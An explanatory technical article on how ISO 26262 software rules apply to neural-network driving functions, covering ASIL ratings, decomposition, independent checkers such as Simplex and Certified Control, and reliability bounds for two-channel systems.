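# Fixed safety limits and independent safety software for machine-learned driving functions under ISO 26262-6

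## Learned driving functions and the software rules of ISO 26262

A learned driving function is software that uses a neural network to steer, brake or plan a path for a road vehicle. A neural network is a mathematical model whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on examples. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and its Part 6 covers software. The first edition, published in 2011, was written for conventional program code and is poorly suited to trained networks. One answer is to leave the network out of the safety claim. Conventional software developed to the standard then sits between the network and the steering and brakes, and enforces limits that engineers fix before the car is released.

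### From sensor data to a command

Most automated cars divide driving into stages. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) feed a perception stage that finds lanes, vehicles and people. A fusion stage merges these findings and locates the car. A planning stage then computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, usually for the next few seconds, and a control stage turns the trajectory into steering and braking commands. Machine learning can implement any of these stages, and a single network can replace nearly all of them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) discusses one such "end-to-end" network, which Bojarski and colleagues trained in 2016 to produce steering commands directly from raw sensor data.

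The learned driver is the machine-learned function whose output needs a limit, whether that output is a steering command, a braking command or a trajectory. The running example is a network that steers and brakes a car on a motorway at 120 km/h, or 33 metres per second. Many times a second, the network receives camera images and the car's speed, and outputs steering and braking commands. Too much steering can send the car across the next lane, and hard braking for no reason can leave it in the path of a lorry.

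### How a hazard becomes an integrity level

ISO 26262 begins with the vehicle and reaches the software late. Engineers list the hazards of a function, meaning the ways in which a malfunction could lead to harm, and pair each hazard with the driving situations in which it could arise. They rate every pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
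- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) and describes how likely the car is to be in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and describes whether the driver or other people can still avert the harm.

A table in Part 3 of the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduce the table in a study for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Its entries follow a simple sum of the class numbers, leaving aside the zero classes:

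| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

An element rated QM (quality management) has no safety requirement under ISO 26262, and the manufacturer's ordinary quality practice is enough. Becker and colleagues point out that even a hazard of the highest severity can be rated QM if the situation is rare enough or easy enough to control.

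Their study of lane centring resembles the running example. On a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h, a system that steers too little can let the car leave the road and hit a rigid obstacle, which gives S3. Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions, which gives E4. An inattentive driver gives C3, and the sum of 10 means ASIL D. With an attentive driver, the same hazard falls to ASIL B. Steering too much is rated ASIL D whether or not the driver is attentive, but that analysis assumes no limit on the torque the system may apply.

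Ratings are less settled when nobody is ready to take the wheel. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for highly automated cars and chose C3 as the cautious value. Eight years later, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still proposes reworking the concept.

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as "prevent excessive steering". Engineers derive requirements from that goal, down to requirements for individual pieces of software, and these inherit the goal's ASIL.

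### What Part 6 requires of software

The current edition of Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) sets out software development in a fixed order. Engineers first specify the software safety requirements. They next design an architecture, which divides the software into components and defines how these interact, and then design and code the units, the smallest pieces that can be tested separately. They then verify each unit, integrate the units and verify the result, and test the finished software. Engineers usually draw this process as a V, with each design step on the descending left side matched to a check on the rising right side.

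A reviewer must be able to trace a hazard through the safety goal and the requirements to the code and its tests, and back again. The rigour of the process depends on the ASIL. Tables in Part 6 mark each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each level. In the 2011 edition, for instance, independent parallel redundancy (a second channel that does the same job) has no recommendation at ASIL A or B, but is recommended at C and highly recommended at D. Other tables cover programming style, with entries such as one entry and one exit point per function, limited use of pointers and no recursion.

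Engineers do not have to show how often the software fails at any point in this process. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) summarises the underlying principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process for BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. It explains that standards rely on working methods proven in past projects because there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. By contrast, developers of a neural network can easily measure its error rate on test data, but they cannot carry out much of the prescribed work.

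### Where a trained network does not fit

Salay and Czarnecki's group at the University of Waterloo made the classic assessments of this mismatch, both based on the 2011 edition. In a 2017 paper, they identified five problem areas across the standard: hazards, types of fault, the use of training sets, the extent of machine learning in the system, and the prescribed techniques. In a 2018 report, they went through Part 6 requirement by requirement and attributed most of the problems to the lack of a specification and the lack of a readable design.

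The left side of the V assumes that engineers can completely specify what a component must do, which they cannot do for a pedestrian detector. Salay and Czarnecki give "less than 8 feet tall" as a condition that practically every pedestrian meets, but many other things meet it too. A description that requires two legs, two arms, a torso, a head and a standing posture covers many pedestrians but misses a person in a wheelchair. The training set does not replace a complete specification. A specification covers an unlimited number of possible inputs, whereas a training set covers only its own examples, and nobody can guarantee that these represent what the car will encounter on the road. In the running example, no engineer can write down which pixel patterns form a lane edge in all conditions of rain, glare and worn paint.

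Salay and Czarnecki responded with partial specifications, requirements on the training data and a "decision gate", under which engineers should program a safety requirement rather than train it if they can specify it completely. In their example, engineers cannot completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which is sufficient for avoiding a collision. Much of the case for a conventional checker depends on replacing a requirement that engineers cannot specify with a stricter one that they can.

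The design obstacle is that reviewers cannot read a network's weights the way they read a program, line by line, to find a wrong branch. Understanding one version of a network also does not reliably help them understand the next, because, as Salay and colleagues note, retraining can produce a network that behaves much the same but has a very different internal structure. End-to-end networks are the extreme case, since they are not even divided into components that an architecture review could examine. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not allow them.

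Salay and Czarnecki put numbers on both obstacles. For each ASIL *a* they computed the weighted share of methods that remain usable,

S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m,a) / Σ R(m,a),

where the sums run over the methods *m*, C is 1 if a method still works and 0 if it does not, and R is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Averaged over the four levels, the results were as follows.

| Condition | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
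|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable design | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, no readable design | 26% | 97% |

A perception network usually has both conditions, a case that was not scored. A method that remains applicable under both must remain applicable under each, so at most 26% of verification and 52% of testing can remain. These figures count methods by the strength of their recommendation and do not measure how many dangerous errors each method would have caught.

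Some of the loss is also less serious than it looks. The 2017 paper found that about 40% of the 34 unit-level techniques it examined do not apply to a trained network at all, but several of these are rules of programming style. For example, a ban on using one variable name for two purposes is meaningless for a network, and its absence creates no danger. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should state the intent of such rules instead of their wording. Black-box tests, which check only inputs and outputs, still apply unchanged, as does fault injection, in which testers deliberately damage the network and observe the effect.

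Even the tests that can be run on a neural network prove less than they do for a conventional program. Testers of conventional code sort inputs into classes that the code treats alike, then try a few from each class and the values at the edges. With a network, two images that look the same to a person may get different outputs, and no written rule marks where the behaviour changes. According to the National Academies report, safety depends on the network responding smoothly between its training examples, which some learning methods do not ensure. The report describes a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Such a network can pass every test drawn from the same collection of pictures and still misclassify a dog in snow. Other failures come from distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and the road. The data may have left out part of the operational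 design domain (the roads, speeds and weather for which engineers designed the function) or come from a simulator, or rare situations may have become common. According to the report, nobody can check before deployment whether the chosen test cases represent the new situations that cars will meet.

Werling and colleagues describe the same difficulty as it arises in a development project. If a car must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre along the road, intensive testing will always turn up violations. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find, but in perception they can only reduce the number of errors, not eliminate them all. The wrong outputs that remain after training and testing are called the residual error.

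### Three standards for three kinds of error

Since 2018 the standards bodies have mostly addressed machine learning in separate documents and left the software part of ISO 26262 unchanged. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor its companion ISO 21448 mentions deep neural networks. ISO covers machine learning in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full standard. Outside ISO, researchers developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety argument for a learned component stage by stage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error.

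ISO is revising Part 6. In January 2024, UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning and appear in 2027 at the earliest. A draft of that edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* is now with ISO's member bodies. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) forecasts publication in the second quarter of 2028 and lists the validation of machine learning among the remaining gaps. Its timetable deserves some caution because it places the member-body draft, which is already out, at the end of 2027. The 2018 edition applies until the new one is published.

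The three documents divide the field by the cause of the dangerous behaviour. Suppose the car in the running example brakes hard on an empty motorway:

| Document | Subject | Possible cause of the braking |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults: hardware or software departs from its design | A flipped bit in memory turns a weak braking command into a strong one |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies: the system works as designed, but the design falls short | The radar cannot separate a steel bridge overhead from a stationary vehicle |
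| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of AI elements | The training images held too few bridge shadows, and the network responds to a shadow as to an obstacle |

ISO/PAS 8800 covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, so it overlaps with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, both of which it tailors and extends. In practice, engineers decide which standard applies to each component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) assigns the trained model and the AI system around it to ISO/PAS 8800, but keeps a conventional pre-processing step under ISO 26262 even when that step is part of the AI system.

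Werling and colleagues doubt that the separation helps once the car drives without supervision. They argue that a software bug, a bit flip, a misclassification and a filter's leftover error can all produce the same false braking, and that two parallel frameworks duplicate work and leave gaps between them. Their objection also supports limiting outputs, because a check on the braking command works the same way whichever of these causes produced the command, provided that the cause lies upstream of the check and does not disturb the check itself.

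### Two meanings of "bound"

Engineers use "bound" to mean either a limit on what the car may be told to do, such as a maximum steering torque, or a limit on how often or by how much the learned driving function may be wrong, such as one lane departure in a thousand hours. Conventional software can enforce a torque limit on every command while the car is moving. Only tests and fleet data can support a claim that the function stays within an error-rate limit, because that claim covers many hours of driving.

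Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with a supervising driver. The driver cannot control extreme steering torque even with both hands firmly on the wheel, so preventing it requires an ASIL D mechanism. A simple steering limiter is enough and needs no cameras. The system can still steer the car gently out of its lane within the limit, but the driver can usually correct that. Werling and colleagues therefore treat these remaining failures as QM and set an illustrative target of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, which field tests can demonstrate.

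The two bounds therefore depend on each other. A tighter torque limit makes each remaining error easier to correct, so the car can tolerate more of them. How far this lowers the ASIL required of the network is open to dispute. Werling and colleagues assign the gentle departure to class C1, "simply controllable", and say that this usually leads to QM. At motorway speed, with S3 and E4, the class numbers add up to 8, which gives ASIL B, the same level that Becker and colleagues gave to insufficient steering with an attentive driver. To reach QM, engineers would have to argue that the crash would be much less severe, or that the departure belongs in class C0.

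The argument also depends on the driver's supervision. Under the SAE levels, the industry's scale of driving automation, the driver supervises constantly up to Level 2. From Level 3, the driver may look away while the system drives. Werling and colleagues conclude that the split between a simple limiter and a QM remainder no longer works at Level 3, because nobody is there to correct the gentle departure in time. The safety software then has to check whether a command suits the road and the traffic, which requires its own sensor data.

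A limit on commands is "static" if engineers fix both its rule and its parameters before release. The permitted value may still vary during a journey. For example, if the rule is that the curvature of the path must not exceed a/v², where *a* is a fixed sideways acceleration and *v* is the speed, doubling the speed cuts the permitted curvature to a quarter, but the formula and *a* stay the same. A limit that a network learned, or that the car retunes as it drives, is not static. Static limits help considerably with Part 6 because each one is a complete specification that a reviewer can read and a tester can try at its edges.

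### Learned driver, checker, actuator, fallback

In the resulting design, the learned driver proposes a command or a trajectory. A checker, which is independent conventional software, compares each proposal with the static bounds and passes it, reduces it to the limit or replaces it. The actuator (the steering motor or brake system) carries out only the checker's output. If the checker rejects a proposal, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler action such as handing control to the human driver, braking in lane or following a stored safe path.

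Salay and Czarnecki already listed this among their architectural patterns as a "safety envelope". A programmed component implements the safety requirement, and the learned component can optimise within it. They wrote that the pattern aims for a zero error rate, which holds only where engineers can specify the safety requirement completely. In their lane-centring study, Becker and colleagues state the same idea as two functional safety requirements. The system must limit its torque to what the situation requires, and it must enter a safe state and notify the driver if a calculated command exceeds that limit.

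In the running example, suppose the network misclassifies a line of fresh tar as the lane edge and commands a sharp turn at 120 km/h. The checker blocks the command because it exceeds the steering limit for that speed, and it does not have to identify the tar to do so. In such a design, the network can be rated QM only if the checker meets the safety requirement by itself and the network cannot interfere with it. ISO 26262 covers these conditions under ASIL decomposition and freedom from interference. If the same tar line causes the network to steer the car slowly towards the next lane, the command stays under every steering limit and the checker does not block it.

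## The case for an independent checker

If every command must pass through a checker that engineers can verify, the car stays within the checker's limits whatever the network does. This holds only if the checker can meet the safety requirement on its own, the network cannot interfere with it, and the two do not fail for the same reason. The checker also needs trustworthy information about the car and the road, which is the hardest condition to meet.

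### Mechanisms named in Part 6

The 2011 edition of Part 6 has two tables of mechanisms from which engineers can build a checker, one for detecting errors and one for handling them. Salay and Czarnecki reproduce both. In the current edition, ISO (2018) moved the lists into notes and changed some of the wording:

| 2011 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|
| Range checks of input and output data | Unchanged |
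| Plausibility check | Adds examples: a reference model of the desired behaviour, assertion checks, comparison of signals from different sources |
| External monitoring facility | Monitoring of program execution by an external element, such as a separate chip or other software acting as a watchdog |
| Static recovery mechanism | Adds examples, such as returning to an earlier state or repeating the calculation |
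| Graceful degradation | Adds that the system prioritises functions to limit the effect of failures on safety |
| Independent parallel redundancy | Becomes two entries: homogeneous redundancy (similar software) and diverse redundancy (dissimilar software in each path) |

In the running example, a range check rejects a steering angle beyond the mechanical range of the steering. A plausibility check compares the requested angle with the car's speed and rejects a sharp turn at 120 km/h. Static recovery returns the software to a known good state. With graceful degradation, the car might stop changing lanes automatically but continue to brake for traffic. A redundant channel would compute its own steering command.

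The 2011 tables also grade each mechanism by ASIL. Salay and colleagues show graceful degradation as recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D, and static recovery as recommended at every level. The 2018 edition has no such grades. Its binding text requires mechanisms for error detection and error handling according to the results of the safety analysis, and its notes only give guidance.

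The new wording on external monitoring matters for learned functions. A watchdog checks that a program runs on time and in the right order, which a network can do even while mistaking a line of tar for the lane edge. A checker of driving commands therefore fits better under plausibility checks or diverse redundancy. The split between the two kinds of redundancy also matters, because running the same network on two computers can expose a hardware fault, but both copies will make the same mistake about the tar.

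Salay and Czarnecki found that range checks work the same way for learned components as for programmed ones. Plausibility checks and external monitoring work only as far as engineers can specify what the component should do. Ready-made platform software does not remove this limitation. *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024), from AUTOSAR, the partnership behind the car industry's common software platform, surveys the mechanisms available on that platform. It concentrates on random faults, such as failing hardware, and leaves design faults to the development process. A network that computes a wrong steering angle on working hardware has no random fault to detect, so engineers have to derive the checker's rules from the vehicle's hazards.

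### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Part 9 of ISO 26262 contains the rules for ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split one safety requirement over redundant elements and may then develop each element to a lower level. The 2011 edition from ISO permits three splits of an ASIL D requirement, and the 2018 edition keeps them:

- ASIL C(D) and ASIL A(D)
- ASIL B(D) and ASIL B(D)
- ASIL D(D) and QM(D)

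The letter in brackets records the level of the original safety goal. If QM counts as 0 and the levels A to D count as 1 to 4, every split adds up to 4. Engineers may choose higher levels than these, but not lower ones.

When engineers split a requirement into redundant ones, the rules say that each new requirement must comply with the original "by itself". If the split is between a function and the mechanism that guards it, the mechanism should receive the higher safety integrity level. According to a note in the rules, such mechanisms are generally smaller and simpler than the function.

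With a learned driver, engineers would like to assign D(D) to the checker and QM(D) to the network. They can test whether this split is legitimate by assuming that the network sends the worst possible command in every cycle and checking whether the safety requirement still holds. A requirement that the curvature of the path must not exceed a/v² still holds, because the checker reduces any larger command to that value. The same checker cannot meet a requirement that the car must not leave its lane unintentionally, because a slow drift never reaches the curvature limit. Unless engineers give the checker its own information about the lane or find another safeguard, such as a supervising driver, the network keeps that requirement at its full ASIL.

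Even in a legitimate split, the network is not entirely exempt. Part 9 still assigns it a safety requirement, although ordinary quality management can be enough to implement it. Three further rules limit what engineers gain:

- Decomposition generally does not apply to the element that switches between channels. The gate that passes or blocks a command therefore stays at ASIL D.
- The targets for random hardware failures do not change. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by participants in the development of the standard, stresses that the method concerns systematic failures and reports that some uses in industry depart from its intent.
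- If switching the function off does not prevent the hazard, engineers must show that the redundant elements will be available when needed. At 120 km/h with nobody watching the road, a car without steering is not safe, so the fallback has to keep working after the checker rejects a command.

### An ASIL B monitor for an ASIL D function

A weaker monitor would be cheaper, and *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) argues that one can be enough. Its framework translates safety rules into formulas about signals over time and generates monitoring software from them. The paper suggests pairing a learned component that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and a verified mechanism that brings the car to a safe state. It describes this as ASIL decomposition but does not give an ASIL for the learned component.

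Under the permitted splits, a monitor at ASIL B(D) has to be paired with a network at ASIL B(D). The network would then have to satisfy the original requirement by itself and go through the Part 6 process at ASIL B, which calls for a specification and a readable design that a trained network lacks. The checker was supposed to make that work unnecessary. For the network to be rated QM, the monitor has to be ASIL D. The safe-state mechanism does not compensate for a lower-rated monitor, because it acts only after the monitor has detected a failure.

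Yang and Wang's own experiment shows how hard it is for such a monitor to meet the requirement alone. They simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and required it to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the camera frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. But with only 31 failures, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

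In both missed cases, the network labelled the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and no rule covered that mistake. Yang and Wang propose a rule that the network must not output "statue" when the object is a pedestrian. A simulator can supply the object's true identity, but a car on the road would need a second perception system to determine it. A rule about detection confidence also cannot be evaluated if the network never detects the pedestrian.

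### What independence takes

Freedom from interference means that a fault in one element cannot make another element violate its safety requirement. Independence is stricter because it also excludes common causes, which disable both elements at once without any fault spreading between them. ASIL decomposition requires independence, and if the elements are not independent enough, both keep the original level. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) applies this rule to automated driving. "DFA" stands for dependent failure analysis, the search for faults that can spread between elements and for causes that can disable both.

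Under the 2018 edition of Part 6, if a computer runs software of different ASILs, engineers must treat all of it according to the highest level unless they can show that the parts can coexist. Without that evidence, a neural network on the same chip as an ASIL D checker would also have to be treated as ASIL D software. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, describes how engineers avoid this in practice.

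The network must not be able to overwrite the checker's limits or program code in memory. Software can keep a second, bit-inverted copy of each safety-related value and compare the two to detect accidental changes. A memory protection unit, a hardware circuit that blocks forbidden access, prevents such changes. ZVEI describes this unit as typical for ASIL C and D. For partitioned software at ASIL D, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262-6 requires dedicated hardware support or an equivalent. The software that sets up the partitions must meet the highest ASIL of any software inside them.

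**Execution time.** Neural networks use a lot of computing time and memory bandwidth, and a checker that has to wait for either may respond too late. At 120 km/h, a car travels 3.3 metres in 100 milliseconds. The 2018 edition therefore counts timing as part of freedom from interference, including the rate, delay and duration of access to shared resources. ZVEI recommends giving safety-related interrupts priority over QM interrupts and using watchdogs to detect delays as early as possible. For ASIL C and D, it also recommends supervising the program's sequence of steps with time stamps.

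Even a checker that works correctly enforces the wrong limit if it receives the wrong speed. If the car travels at 33 metres per second but the checker receives half that value, the rule a/v² permits four times the correct curvature. ZVEI works through a similar case, a steering lock that must engage only when the car is stationary. The analysis identified a false speed of zero as dangerous, and the remedy was to accept zero only after a checksum and a sequence counter confirm the message. The speed signal also had to meet ASIL D at the input. The checksum and counter detect messages that were changed or lost in transit, but they can't detect a wrong measurement that the sensor sends in a valid message.

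Separate processors do not help if they share a power supply that fails. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires an analysis of dependent failures wherever the safety argument relies on independence, and an annex to Part 9 provides a framework for identifying them. Some common causes of failure involve no fault. For example, low sun can blind the network's camera and the checker's camera at the same time while both work as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem. Engineers can reduce the risk by using different kinds of sensors, but this does not help if the engineers themselves share a mistaken assumption about traffic.

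### Simplex, doer/checker and Certified Control

The idea of guarding a complex controller with a simple one is older than learned driving. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes it as the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs the system and a simpler, verifiable controller can take over. The hard part is timing the switch. Switching at the limit is too late, because the car needs time and space to respond. Engineers therefore first calculate the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover without breaking a limit, and the complex controller may be used only while the system is inside that set.

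In a car, the checker must therefore use speed and position as well as the latest command. A steering angle that is harmless in the middle of the lane can be dangerous 20 centimetres from a barrier. Salay and Czarnecki adapted Simplex to perception. In their example, the system uses a learned pedestrian detector while the detector's confidence is high. When confidence is low, it switches to a conservative rule that treats every object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This version has a weakness that Sha's does not. The network's own confidence triggers the switch, so the conservative rule is not applied when the network is confidently wrong.

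Philip Koopman applied a closely related pattern, called doer/checker, to automated driving. The doer computes the driving commands and the checker tests them. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Michael Wagner argued that the doer can have a low ASIL if the checker has a high one and can detect every dangerous failure of the doer. They also noted that a broken checker is easy to overlook, because the car drives normally until the doer makes a mistake. The checker therefore needs its own tests while the car is in use. In the basic pattern, a detected failure shuts the function down, so a car without an attentive driver needs a second system that can bring it to a stop.

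In both patterns, the checker must determine on its own whether a command is safe. *Certified Control* (2021), by Daniel Jackson and colleagues, shifts part of this work to the complex controller, which must submit a certificate with each proposed action containing evidence that the action is safe. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. The monitor can be small because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. The controller may use any method to find the evidence, including a neural network.

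The main example uses lidar. The controller selects laser points that show a clear path ahead and presents them to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor checks that the points are far enough away, and close enough together that no obstacle could fit between them. It does not have to recognise objects or filter out reflections from falling snow, because the controller has already selected the points. If the controller selects badly, the certificate fails and the car brakes. The monitor still needs genuine sensor readings. It also needs to be given the stretch of road that the points must cover, because a valid certificate for the neighbouring lane would not protect the car.

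### How much a simple second channel adds

The patterns above are ways for a checker to catch a dangerous command, but they don't establish how much safer the car becomes. Multiplying the failure rates of the network and the checker gives the rate at which both fail only if their failures are independent. Suppose the network fails on 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the system must act correctly to avoid harm) and the checker fails on 1 in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in 10 million demands.

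The network and the checker rarely fail independently, because some situations are difficult for both. Suppose 1 in 500 demands occurs in dense fog, where the network fails 1 time in 20 and the checker fails half the time, and suppose neither ever fails in clear weather. Overall, the network fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and the checker on 1 in 1,000. Even if their failures within the fog are independent, the joint failure rate is 1/500 × 1/20 × 1/2, or 1 in 20,000. That is 500 times the rate of 1 in 10 million obtained by multiplying their overall rates.

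Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way around this problem in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). They replaced the failure rate of the simple channel with the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would ever fail on any demand. Call the complex channel A and the simple channel B. Let *p* be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand and *q* the probability that B is imperfect. Either channel alone can keep the system safe, so the system fails only if both fail. The result follows in three steps:

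1. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect. This gives P(system fails) = P(A and B fail | B imperfect) × q.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. The first factor is therefore at most P(A fails | B imperfect).
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about the program and does not vary from one demand to the next, so it does not change the chance that A fails on a random demand. The first factor is therefore at most p.

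The system's failure probability per demand is then at most

P(system fails) ≤ p × q.

With p = 10⁻⁴ and q = 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁷, the same as the naive product. The fog does not undermine this bound as it did the product, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect checker fails whenever the network does.

Step 3 treats *p* and *q* as known numbers, but engineers have only estimates, so the bound also requires that their doubts about the two be unrelated. If the same team misunderstood how lorries merge and wrote the mistake into both the training data and the checker's rules, a higher *p* would go with a higher *q*. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a probability, C, that such a shared misunderstanding makes both channels fail. In the worst case, the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p × q. With C = 10⁻⁵, this is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a hundred times the original bound.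 Reducing *p* or *q* further would then hardly help, and engineers would do better to look for shared assumptions.

The bound also covers only missed dangers, not harm from false interventions such as hard braking on an empty motorway. It assumes that the fallback works once the checker rejects a command.

Engineers can estimate *p* by testing the network on many demands, but they cannot measure *q* this way because a single program is either perfect or not. Setting *q* to 10⁻³ means judging that about 1 in 1,000 checkers developed with the same care would contain a fault that matters. ISO 26262 assigns no such number to ASIL D, so engineers have to justify it from the program's simplicity, the proofs and the tests.

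Proofs and tests compare the program with its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If engineers set the permitted sideways acceleration too high for a wet road, a checker with flawless code will pass dangerous commands on wet curves. A proof would confirm only that the checker enforces the limit as written. The bound describes safety on the road only if *q* includes the chance that the limit is wrong. Keeping the program short lowers the risk of coding errors but does little to lower the risk of a wrong limit.

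### A checker that has to see

The case is strongest for a checker that needs only the car's speed and the requested steering angle, but such a checker misses many dangerous commands. Holding a steady speed is correct on an empty road but can be fatal behind a stationary lorry, and the checker can distinguish the two only if it has data about the lorry. Getting that data requires perception, which in most automated cars is itself learned. If the checker uses the driving network's own list of objects, it will miss any lorry that the network missed. If it uses a second neural network, engineers have to justify that network under the same rules that the first could not satisfy.

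One answer is to ask the checker an easier question. Salay and Czarnecki's "detect obstacles within 10 meters" replaces recognition with mere existence, and Perception Simplex, developed by Sha with Ayoosh Bansal and colleagues, applies this idea to lidar. According to Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, its safety layer uses a conventional geometric algorithm that groups laser points into objects. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

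y ≥ kx + b,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings of the algorithm. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.2 metres, for example, the guarantee would cover an obstacle 0.7 metres tall up to a distance of 50 metres. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop within the guaranteed distance. Below that speed, the safety layer brakes for any obstacle that the network has missed.

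The drawback is unnecessary braking. The safety layer has no lane data, so it treats everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's path, and its only response is a full stop. Synergistic Simplex reduces unnecessary braking by letting the two layers exchange information.

When a proposed action breaks a constraint, the checker sends the constraint back to the network and requests a new proposal. It tests the new proposal the same way and brakes if that fails too. Bansal and colleagues prove that the final action always satisfies the constraints if the test never approves an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the safety layer operates within the conditions for which engineers verified it. The network can propose any action, because no proposal reaches the actuators without passing the test.

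Information from the network to the checker is more delicate, because a wrong input could disable the check. Bansal and colleagues draw the car's software as a graph whose arrows show where an error can spread, and then divide the learned functions by their relation to the learned obstacle detector that the checker guards:

| Position of the learned function | Example | May the checker use its output? |
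|---|---|---|
| Independent: no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: its errors can reach the obstacle detector | Shared pre-processing of sensor data | No, one error could defeat both the detector and the checker |
| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | Refinement of detected obstacles | Excluded, because it creates a loop that the analysis does not cover |

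In their design, the checker uses the learned lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores any others. They tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, so that the car behaved as if the network had missed a parked obstacle. They ran each setup ten times.

| Setup | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: runs that finished the route | Average time of finished runs |
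|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Checker with learned lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, no setup finished the route. The network alone hit the obstacle in every run, and with either checker the car braked to a stop, which ended the run. The network in that simulator could not accept constraints from the checker, so Bansal and colleagues tested this separately in the nuPlan simulator. There, the car got past the obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

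The gain in usability is clear even with ten runs per setup, but the CARLA tests had clear weather and no traffic. The guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues note that it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, as on a motorway with separated carriageways, but it does not cover crossing traffic.

The guarantee also assumes that the lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this to the usual assumption that the brakes work, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe in any case. They also calculate what happens when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone leads to a dangerous action, f₂ the same for the missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the checker. The probability of a dangerous action is then

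- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the network alone,
- f₁ with Perception Simplex, and
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ when the checker uses the lane detection.

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on f₂ and f₃. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three results are 0.91, 0.10 and about 0.51. In the running example, a misplaced lane edge could cause the checker to classify a stationary lorry as being in the neighbouring lane, and the car would release the throttle when it should brake.

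How often the two functions fail together is therefore crucial, but it cannot be determined from the graph. The graph has no path between them, so an error in one does not spread to the other, which corresponds to freedom from interference. Both could still fail from a common cause. In the CARLA experiment, a single network produced both the lane estimates and the object detections from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unfamiliar road surface could make both wrong.

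The comparison with brakes is also weak under ISO 26262, because engineers develop the braking system to the ASIL of its safety requirements but have no equivalent process for a learned lane detector. If the checker needs correct lane edges to meet an ASIL D requirement, the lane detector must also meet a safety requirement, and the safety claim again depends on part of the network.

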